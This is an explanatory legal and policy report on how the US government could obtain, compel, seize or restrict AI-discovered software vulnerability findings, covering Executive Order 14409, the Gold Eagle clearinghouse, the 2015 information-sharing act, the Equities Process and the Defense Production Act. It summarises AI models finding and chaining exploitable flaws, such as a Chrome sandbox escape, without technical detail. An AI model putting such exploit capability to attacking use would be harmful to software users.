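# Legal powers governments could use to compel, seize or classify privately held knowledge of software vulnerabilities

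## What is vulnerability knowledge, and what could a government do to its holder?

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do things its owner does not permit, such as reveal private files or run a stranger's commands. Hardware can contain such mistakes too. Anyone who learns of a vulnerability can help repair it or secretly use it, so security researchers, software makers, criminals and intelligence agencies have long searched for them. In 2026 AI developers began searching on a large scale. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI now find thousands of vulnerabilities, and a company that runs such a model may know of a weakness in a widely used operating system before the system's maker, its users or any government does.

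Several American laws let the federal government obtain private information or restrict its disclosure, though Congress wrote most of them for other purposes. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business. The FBI can demand certain customer records with a national security letter, without a judge's approval. Agents can obtain search warrants, and the government can take property if it pays for it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials order that a patent application be kept secret, the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapon information secret from the moment it is created, and export controls restrict what a company may send or tell to foreigners. Whether any of these powers applies to knowledge of a software flaw that an AI model found depends a good deal on what form the knowledge takes and what the government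 wants done with it.

### Flaws, exploits and findings

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that somebody can use against the program's owner. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic uses the term zero-day for a flaw that the software's developers did not previously know about. Security specialists often extend the term to flaws that the developers know about but have not yet patched. The wider sense is more useful for discussing government powers, since users are exposed either way.

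An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability. Knowing that a flaw exists does not provide a way to use it, and because modern products have several layers of protection, an attacker often needs a chain of flaws. The Czech technology site Root.cz described such a chain in *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*. Anthropic claims that an unreleased research model combined four flaws in the Chrome browser so that loading a web page on a Mac started a program outside the browser's sandbox, the sealed area for untrusted code. The tests took place in Anthropic's own laboratory, and Root.cz cautions that only Anthropic vouches for the results.

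A finding is the record of one vulnerability. *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what Anthropic's records hold: the name of the project, the exact version of the code, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps that reproduce it and a fingerprint of the proof of concept, which is a small input or program that triggers the flaw. Anyone who obtains such a record has much of what they need to build an exploit. Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. The hash is a string computed from the record that reveals nothing of its contents, but outsiders can use it later to check that nobody has altered the record. An official who reads this public ledger can therefore learn that a record exists and roughly when Anthropic made it, but not which product it concerns.

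Coordinated disclosure is the custom by which someone who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately and publishes only after a patch or a deadline. Practitioners call the period of silence an embargo. The industry's convention, as Anthropic described it in May 2026, is 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Anthropic is shortening its own deadlines. For reports it sends from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 30 days for flaws of critical or high severity, 45 days for the rest, and seven days for any flaw attackers are already using. The company no longer expects a reported flaw to stay private for months, because a bug that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to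 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

### How many flaws AI models have found

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organisations access to the model so that they could search important software for flaws. At that point, Anthropic wrote, makers had yet to patch over 99% of what the model had found. Six weeks later the company opened a public dashboard for its own searches of open-source software, meaning code that anyone may read and reuse. The first count, which a post on a mailing list preserves at Openwall (2026), a security site, was 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects and 97 patched. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for its whole process:

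| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models proposed | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic and the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, have patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The upper rows matter more for the question of government power, because an agency that wanted flaws nobody else knows about would start with the backlog of unreported ones. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without outside review, so it has reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 flaws that the firms confirmed. That leaves about 4,100. Some of these will be duplicates or bugs that somebody else had already reported, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws are waiting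 because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them.

Outsiders have doubts about the figures. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in the public ledger in November, while the dashboard showed 629, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He had found a similar gap two months earlier and could not reconcile it. The severity ratings are also disputed. Garrity calculated in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that, among findings with both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% critical or high and the maintainers 51.3%. Security expert Bruce Schneier complained in a blog post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. These doubts don't show that the flaws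 are imaginary, but they do suggest that a government that demanded "all critical findings" would receive findings that nobody had fully sorted, with many of the severity labels supplied by the model.

The dashboard also leaves out most of the total. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, while Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code had found about 5,500 by October. The partner figure comes from a survey for which only 33 organisations supplied data, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), which put the number of patches at over 9,300. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher. Even by the survey count alone, far more of the knowledge comes from customers' work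 than from the developer's own research.

OpenAI publishes less, but its numbers are of a similar order. In November it previewed GPT-6 Cyber, claiming at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and giving a figure of 948 for the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers. Press accounts differ on what the 948 are. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a CyberScoop report that the model developed exploits for that many vulnerabilities, and a TechCrunch report that OpenAI scanned for and prepared patches covering 948 "potential issues". A legal power might well reach a list of possible bugs with patches attached but not a collection of working attack tools, or the reverse.

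### Where the knowledge sits

Knowledge of a single flaw can exist in four forms. The simplest is a written report, a document that its holder (the private company or person that has the finding) can copy, redact or send to a maintainer. Once the maintainer has it, the holder no longer controls every copy.

An exploit is software that works even for someone who does not understand it, so releasing one is usually more dangerous than releasing a description of the vulnerability.

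A customer's stored session, the record of what the customer asked a model to do and what came back, is a less clear case. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Max Justicz, a co-founder of the start-up Charge Robotics, pointed an OpenAI model at code in which he had once found a bug and asked for others as bad or worse. Within two hours the model had found a flaw that could let an attacker take control of servers running Ubuntu, a common version of Linux. Justicz told the project responsible, which patched it. In a case like this, the finding is produced on the developer's computers although none of its staff were looking for it. OpenAI's security tools can work in the same way for companies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes scans of a customer's code that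 run in OpenAI's cloud, and a desktop option that scans copies on the customer's own machine. A developer may therefore store details of a flaw that none of its staff has read about, next to the customer's private source code.

An AI model can also find the flaw again. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) summarises an Anthropic test of this on 21 old bugs in four open-source projects. All were logic bugs, where software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. The researchers gave each model the unpatched source code, without the patch or any hint of which rule the code broke, and allowed three attempts per bug. A bug counted as rediscovered when the model submitted an input that made the patched and unpatched versions behave differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 five and Claude Mythos 5.2 fifteen. Memory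 may explain some of this, since the newer models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing any code, but Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine bugs that no model could recall. The results apply only roughly to vulnerabilities, because a logic bug need not be a security flaw.

Rediscovery also happens outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and that the security company Wiz found the same flaw independently. Garrity counted 18 flaws on Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. A government that controls one company's copy of a finding therefore has only weak control over the flaw, and that control weakens as more people have capable models.

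### Five things a government could do

A government could require the holder to report what it already knows. The holder keeps its own copy, so it can still warn the maker of the product. If the holder had agreed to tell nobody but the maker, the main harm to it is having to break that promise.

An order to do new work is much more burdensome than an order to hand over existing findings. Officials might tell a developer to use its model to search a certain brand of router for vulnerabilities and hand over any it finds. The company would have to devote staff time and computing power to the search. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Vanguard USA.

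A government can seize a copy without the holder's cooperation. Agents with legal authority take a disk or make an image of a server, then sort through the contents themselves. They may also take a great deal of data unrelated to the flaw. The holder usually still has the file afterwards, unlike the owner of a seized factory or ship.

A government can ban a holder from disclosing a vulnerability without learning anything new itself. If the ban covered telling the product's maker, it would leave the flaw open for everyone who uses the product. Private parties also impose confidentiality on each other by contract. Anthropic at first required Glasswing's participants to keep their discoveries confidential, and relaxed the rule after critics argued that it left smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. But a company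 can refuse to sign a contract, and breaking one seldom leads to prison.

A restriction on transfer abroad lets the holder share the knowledge with Americans but requires a licence to share it with anyone else. Volunteers in many countries maintain open-source software, so even an ordinary report to a maintainer may count as a transfer abroad. The government can restrict an AI model in the same way. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly briefing, reported that in June 2026 the government used export-control authority to pull an Anthropic cyber model three days after its release to vetted defenders.

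Under US constitutional law, the president can do any of these things to a private company only with authority from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself. The Supreme Court enforced this rule against President Truman in the steel seizure case of 1952, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. An executive order binds federal agencies because their officials work under the president, but it binds outsiders only as far as a statute or constitutional power allows. An action with such authority can still be unlawful, because the Constitution separately protects speech, property and privacy from unreasonable searches. Without authority, the government can still ask, pay or bargain, but the company can refuse.

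### A case of 100 findings

To compare the powers, suppose an American developer's model has produced 100 vulnerability findings and nobody has patched any of the flaws. The findings fall into four groups.

| Findings | Where the flaws are | Who has the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Open-source code | The developer, and the maintainers once it tells them |
| 20 | Commercial products of US companies | The developer and the makers, under embargo |
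| 15 | Code that a customer searched with the model | The customer, with the session stored in its account on the developer's systems |
| 5 | Code that government testers searched during early access to the model | The testers, and the developer if it kept a record |

A demand for "every vulnerability known to the company" would clearly cover the first 80. It is much less clear that the company knows of the 15 in the customer's account, and handing them over would reveal the customer's secrets as well as its own. Handing over the 20 under embargo could break promises to third parties. A ban on disclosure would do the most damage among the 60, because the developer may be the only one able to warn the maintainers. It would also do the least good there in the long run, because the code is public and a rival could analyze it with its own model.

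The government already has the five vulnerabilities that its own testers found, so it needs no power to obtain them. It might want to stop the developer from reporting them to the software makers, and then it would matter whether the information belongs to the government, the developer or both. An order for new work would target the model, not any of the 100 vulnerabilities. Anyone with access to the model and the code could probably use it to find many of the same flaws again.

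## How does the US government get AI-found flaws today without forcing anyone?

Since June 2026 the federal government has mostly relied on requests, asking companies to send vulnerability findings to a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle and AI developers to let officials use their strongest models before release. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes it safer for companies to agree. A separate policy, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, covers what agencies do with flaws they already hold.

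### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. In it, he claims authority under the Constitution and federal law in general, not under any particular statute, and he instructs federal officials, not companies.

In section 2(d), Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The Treasury was to consult the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cyber policy, the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The clearinghouse works "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities. It coordinates scanning so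 that companies don't search the same code twice, finds and validates vulnerabilities, and sets priorities for patching. This clause doesn't require developers to submit any of the flaws they find. Because the clearinghouse also finds flaws itself, it may hold some that no company submitted.

Section 3(a) requires officials to build a classified test of models' cyber ability and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models cross it and become covered frontier models. The designation imposes no duty on the developer and only identifies the models that the next clause addresses.

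Section 3(b) of the order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the model's release to other trusted partners, though news accounts, including CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, describe this as access before release. Developers often give cyber models to vetted defenders first, so officials would have the model before those defenders did.

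This access lets the government find flaws itself, since testers could use the model on any code they chose for a month. The order requires terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property, permitted use and nondisclosure, which seem intended mainly to protect the developer's model. The order leaves unclear whether those terms also cover flaws that testers find in someone else's product using the model.

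Industry welcomed section 3(c), under which nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, presents this as a general assurance, but it does not cover demands for findings, and section 5 preserves whatever authority other laws give agencies. Section 5 also denies outsiders any right to enforce the order in court. An official who wanted to compel a report would need a statute, but section 3(c) would not block the demand.

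Some observers doubt that the early access is voluntary in practice. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argued that in its first eight weeks the process had no legal basis and rested only on government pressure and the laboratories' likely judgment that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Her account of the companies' motives is an inference. During those weeks, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", though a company that expects to submit more models has an incentive to speak well of it.

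### The unpublished framework

The framework met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The testing metrics are also secret (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, officials had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and people familiar with it told Politico that it would cover only American developers' top products.

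By 10 September the White House had published nothing. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or admit that one took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking for the document. De Mooy pointed out that export-control thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, have long been public, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

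The terms on use and nondisclosure of findings are missing. Semafor's columnist defended the secrecy, arguing that early access gives the government a head start that could be valuable for offensive cyber operations as well as defence. A software maker might oppose the secrecy, since that head start could leave its product unpatched while an agency decides whether the flaw is useful.

### How Gold Eagle works

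The White House launched the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline. The White House (2026) claimed at launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities using the government's "existing authorities", but gave no figures. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that officials had not specified which agency would run daily operations or how they would protect sensitive data. It also stressed that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order them.

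Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that anyone may submit a report through a web platform called VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. The CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University group that has coordinated disclosures since 1988, built VINCE and opened it in 2020. The administration has not named the participating companies, but Anthropic has said it will take part.

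The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks for much the same details that Anthropic records. It also asks for a proof of concept if possible, the conditions an attacker needs and the tools the reporter used. Reporters may use a pseudonym and add comments that the center will not share with the product's maker.

In August CISA and the Treasury released the software that handles these reports in bulk. ExecutiveGov reported that it checks that the flaws are real and merges duplicates, and that reports meeting CISA's standards open a case in VINCE. The merging matters because different companies' models keep finding the same bugs. CISA then works with the product's maker on a fix and aims for the agency, the maker and the reporter to publish at the same time, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. If a maker does not respond, CISA has long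 reserved the right to publish after 45 days. The agency still directs people with ordinary reports to VINCE itself, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

It has become harder to tell who holds the records. In a July article in the National Law Review, lawyers at K&L Gates took some reassurance from the role of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which includes the CERT Coordination Center. The institute is a federally funded research centre, so it must stay independent and generally may not compete with private companies. The lawyers also found it odd that the Department of War sponsors the institute while the Treasury leads Gold Eagle. CISA has since moved its casework to a successor platform, VINCE-NT, where all reports meant for the agency have had to go since 17 November. If CISA keeps those records itself, the institute's independence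 gives a company's findings less protection.

CISA has legal authority to receive vulnerability information that others choose to share. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites one statute that lets the agency receive information about vulnerabilities relating to critical infrastructure, and another that lets the Homeland Security secretary set policies for coordinating disclosure. Congress gave CISA a subpoena power in the defence act for 2021, but the agency can use it only to identify the owner of a vulnerable device connected to the internet, not to obtain a company's findings.

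### What critics said, and what has come of it

Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration agency, said companies know little about what protection they would receive for reporting a flaw and may hesitate most when no fix exists yet. The government would gain most from hearing about those flaws.

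Another worry is whether the government has the capacity to act on the reports it receives. The consultancy Luta Security wrote in July that a clearinghouse without the internal processes to do so is "an organism without a digestive system". CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. It has since added more than 200 people in critical roles and expects over 400 more, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

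Gold Eagle also has private competitors. The Linux Foundation runs a similar programme called Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the security company Chainguard started another, Athena, with Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. So an AI developer can get help with coordination without telling the government anything. To attract findings, Gold Eagle has to offer something these programmes lack, most likely legal protection or access to agencies that know which flaws attackers are using.

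Little is public about results. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting head of vulnerability management, said on 28 October that Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system to sort incoming reports. He gave no count of reports received or flaws patched. He argued that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored" and said he needs proof of impact before telling anyone to act. An agency that takes this view has little use for a company's entire unsorted backlog. CISA might still help Anthropic clear its backlog of unreported findings, but a better intake system does not help volunteers write fixes faster.

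### The 2015 act: protection for companies that share

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 because companies feared that warning the government, or each other, about threats would lead to lawsuits and regulatory action. The act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", which include information needed to describe a security vulnerability or a method of exploiting one. An ordinary finding fits this definition well, but a polished attack tool might go beyond what is needed to describe the flaw.

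A company that follows the act when sharing information has a defence against lawsuits over the sharing and an exemption from antitrust law. The public cannot obtain the information through freedom-of-information requests, the company keeps its trade-secret rights, and regulators may not use what it shared to punish its lawful activities. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. When it shares electronically with the government, protection from lawsuits generally depends on using the Department of Homeland Security's channel, so a company that emailed a finding to a contact at the NSA would probably not be protected.

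The act also leaves existing contracts in force, so it would not excuse the developer in the example of 100 findings for breaking an embargo or its agreement with a customer.

The act also limits agencies to using what they receive for cybersecurity purposes and a short list of others, such as preventing deaths or prosecuting certain crimes. A cybersecurity purpose means protecting a system or its data, so the natural reading is that an agency may not turn a submitted flaw into a spying tool.

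Under the 2015 act's "anti-tasking restriction", nothing in the act permits a federal agency to require a company to provide information, or to make a federal contract or grant depend on whether the company shares indicators. Another provision protects companies that choose not to take part. These clauses stop an agency from finding a power to compel in the act, but they don't repeal any such power in another statute.

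Federal News Network reported that the act lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, before Congress extended it to 30 September. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Under the act's sunset clause, information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected, but information they share during one does not get that protection.

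The administration has asked for a ten-year renewal of the act, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants the bill to address free speech concerns. Trade associations told House leaders in July that the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the act. Experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, also want a long-term renewal (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

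The act ends on 11 December unless Congress extends it, and as of 3 December it was unclear whether Congress would. That day John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took the first procedural step towards a package of government funding and possibly the defence bill, with votes expected the following week (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*). Negotiators had not released the text. The funding bill could include another short extension, as one did in September.

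Wiley Rein's lawyers suggest that participation contracts could fill a gap. These contracts could settle confidentiality between a company and an agency, but they cannot exempt competitors from antitrust law or block a lawsuit by someone who never signed.

### What agencies do with flaws they hold

Federal agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it for espionage, policing or military use. "Equities" are the interests each agency has at stake. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017.

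An agency that learns of a newly discovered flaw that isn't publicly known must submit it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies then have five business days to claim an interest. Those that claim one discuss the flaw, and if they cannot agree, a board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and from departments including Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The members consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, what intelligence it could yield and how keeping it could harm American companies. If they choose disclosure, the agency that submitted the flaw should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. If they keep the flaw, they review the decision every year.

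The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, ten of which had first come up in earlier years. It gave no figure for the flaws that agencies kept secret.

None of this governs a private company's findings. The charter is an executive policy that binds agencies. It applies only once the government knows of a flaw, and it gives officials no way to obtain one. The charter also treats a flaw as publicly known as soon as the maker is aware of it, so the board has nothing to decide when a developer reports a bug to the maker.

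Whether the equities process covers a Gold Eagle report is less clear when the maker does not yet know of the flaw. A federal agency then knows of a zero-day, which on its face could bring the flaw within the charter. CISA's practice suggests that the flaw would be disclosed, as do the 2015 act's limits on use while the act remains in force. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a part in forming the clearinghouse but does not mention the equities process. A company worried that the government might withhold the flaw can tell the maker before telling Gold Eagle.

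### The five findings made by government testers

The remaining five findings in the example came from officials who searched code with a developer's model during early access. Since federal employees discovered the flaws, the equities process should apply unless the software's maker already knows of them. But under the charter, agreements with private partners, including nondisclosure agreements, may restrict what the government can disclose, and the order requires nondisclosure terms for early access. If those terms make the test results confidential to the developer, an agency might need the developer's consent to warn the maker. If they let only the government disclose the results, the developer might be unable to warn the maker itself.

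The 2015 act offers little help because its protections cover what companies share, not what officials discover. If the developer has a log of the session, the equities process would not stop the developer from reporting the five flaws. Only the access agreement might prevent that, or classification if it applies to such findings.

Agencies also use these models outside the early-access framework. In July SecurityWeek relayed reports that CISA was scanning government software with Anthropic's Mythos. Gazlay said in October that his team had used a frontier model to turn a minor flaw that could only disrupt a service into one that let an attacker run code remotely. In those cases the agency's contract for using the model sets the terms between the agency and the developer. Inside or outside the framework, a developer could remove much of the uncertainty with a clause that gives testers a deadline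 for reporting flaws to the makers of the affected products. It is not public whether OpenAI or Anthropic has obtained such a clause.

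## Can the Defense Production Act force a developer to report flaws or to search for them?

A developer can decline to join Gold Eagle or to give officials early access to its models. An agency that wanted to compel it would probably look first at the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the president direct civilian industry toward military needs. Two parts of it are relevant to software flaws. Title I lets the president require a company to accept government orders and put them ahead of its other work. It also lets him allocate materials and services. Section 705 lets him demand information. The government pays for what it orders under Title I but not for information it demands under section 705.

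Section 705 probably lets the government demand written findings, though a company could reasonably argue against handing over the most sensitive details. Title I lets an agency buy the searches that a developer already sells and have its orders filled first, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers work that the developer doesn't sell. Neither provision is a good basis for ordering a company to keep a flaw secret.

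Officials also have to connect any demand to the national defense, which is easy. The act's definition covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems whose failure would seriously harm the country's security, economy or public health. A flaw in the software that runs a power grid clearly falls within it. Congress added space programmes to the definition in 1970, emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure protection in 2003 and homeland security in 2009, according to notes in the U.S. Code. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that presidents of both parties have used the expanding definition to subsidise industries they favour.

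### How a rated order works

Suppose the Department of Homeland Security wants an AI developer to scan the software that controls water-treatment plants. Before anyone can put a priority rating on the order, an official has to determine in writing that the programme is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama used to delegate most of the act's powers in 2012, gives that decision to the defense secretary for military programmes, the energy secretary for energy, and the homeland security secretary for almost everything else. It also puts the commerce secretary in charge of priorities for any service that no other department covers, which would include software.

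The Commerce Department's regulations, known as the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, allow agencies such as Homeland Security to place rated orders themselves. Each order must include a rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that the company has to follow the regulations. Orders rated DX, for the most urgent programmes, take priority over those rated DO, and both take priority over ordinary business.

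The developer then has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), an emergency-preparedness order must state its own deadline, which can be as short as six hours if a hazard has already struck or 12 if one is imminent.

A company usually has to accept a rated order. FEMA's page *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* reproduces the basic rule that a company must take every rated order and fill it regardless of its other orders, without charging more or imposing different terms than it does for comparable customers. The developer may therefore have to delay other customers' work. It also has to pass the rating on to its suppliers, so a developer that rents computers from a cloud company would send that company a rated order too.

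The exceptions matter more for software flaws. A company must reject an order if it can't meet the delivery date, but it can't use commitments to ordinary customers as the reason, and it must offer the earliest date it can manage. It may reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, if it doesn't supply the item or perform the service ordered, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years. Commerce can override these optional grounds. A company that thinks an order is unfair can ask Commerce for an exception, but it must comply in the meantime unless Commerce grants relief.

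Wilfully disobeying an order under the act is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is trivial for a large AI developer, but executives would worry about prison, and the government can also ask a court to order compliance. Section 707 protects companies from having to pay damages for anything they do because they are complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid, so customers whose scans the developer postponed to comply would have no claim for the delay.

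### Allocation orders

The allocation power in Title I lets the president divide goods, services and production capacity among users and attach whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Commerce's regulations provide for three kinds of allocation order. Officials can make a company set aside capacity for future rated orders, cap how much of something anyone may use for a given purpose, or issue a directive ordering a company to do something or stop doing it.

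A company has less room to refuse an allocation order than a rated order. *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, a rule in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), requires the company to accept every such order. If it can't comply fully, it must tell Commerce at once, explain why, and comply as far as it can until Commerce changes the order. The rule contains no exception for things the company doesn't sell.

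Commerce's stated policy, however, is to allocate only when supplies are too short for rated orders to meet defense needs, or when rated orders would severely disrupt the economy for a prolonged period. The act also bars the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship. The statute and Executive Order 13603 require these findings only for controlling civilian distribution, so an agency can place an ordinary rated order without showing that anything is scarce. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, instead describes them as a condition for any use of Title I.

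During the Korean War the government used its allocation power to ration aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. During the pandemic it used the power to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits to domestic use. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both uses and draws on James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that officials have barely used the power since the Korean War. Courts have therefore had little occasion to decide how far its broad wording goes.

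### The threat to Anthropic in February 2026

The government came close to using Title I against an AI developer in February 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring all the department's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by 27 February.

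Writing the next day, Rozenshtein distinguished two things the government might demand. The likelier one was Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set whatever conditions he likes. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service, so Claude without them was a product it did not sell. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favoured the government. He also cited the view of Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the act applies to AI, that neither side would win easily.

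The harsher demand would have been for Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the safety limits from the model itself. Rozenshtein considered this much closer to ordering a new product. The government could have cited the act's definition of services, which includes developing a critical technology item, but he doubted that courts would accept the argument. He compared the demand to the FBI's attempts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which relied on a law that gave the government much less explicit power.

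Anthropic refused the terms. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. No order under the act followed, probably because the government had decided to do without Claude. An order under Title I depends on the premise that the company's services are needed for the national defense, and Rozenshtein had already pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with calling the company a risk. The Pentagon also had alternatives, because other leading developers had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had done so for classified work.

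An agency seeking one developer's findings would have less reason to drop its demand, because it couldn't buy the same records elsewhere, although another company's model might rediscover many of the flaws. The agency might not need to issue an order. Baker has observed that officials can sometimes get what they want through consultation because a company knows the power exists. A developer might well have Hegseth's threat in mind when deciding whether to contribute to a voluntary clearinghouse.

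### Can officials order something a company does not sell?

AI developers sell access to models and scanning services. They generally give their own findings to maintainers for free, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sells a catalogue of unpatched flaws. Whether the government could use Title I to demand those findings therefore depends largely on whether it covers only a company's usual products.

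According to Baker, FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the broad view that a company may have to accept contracts for things it doesn't ordinarily make. The act's text gives this view some support. The president may require acceptance by "any person he finds to be capable" of doing the work, whatever that person's past business. The act also defines services to include any effort that national defense programmes need. The right to refuse an order for an unfamiliar product appears only in Commerce's regulations, and Commerce can suspend it. Congress has renewed the act many times without narrowing its wording on these points.

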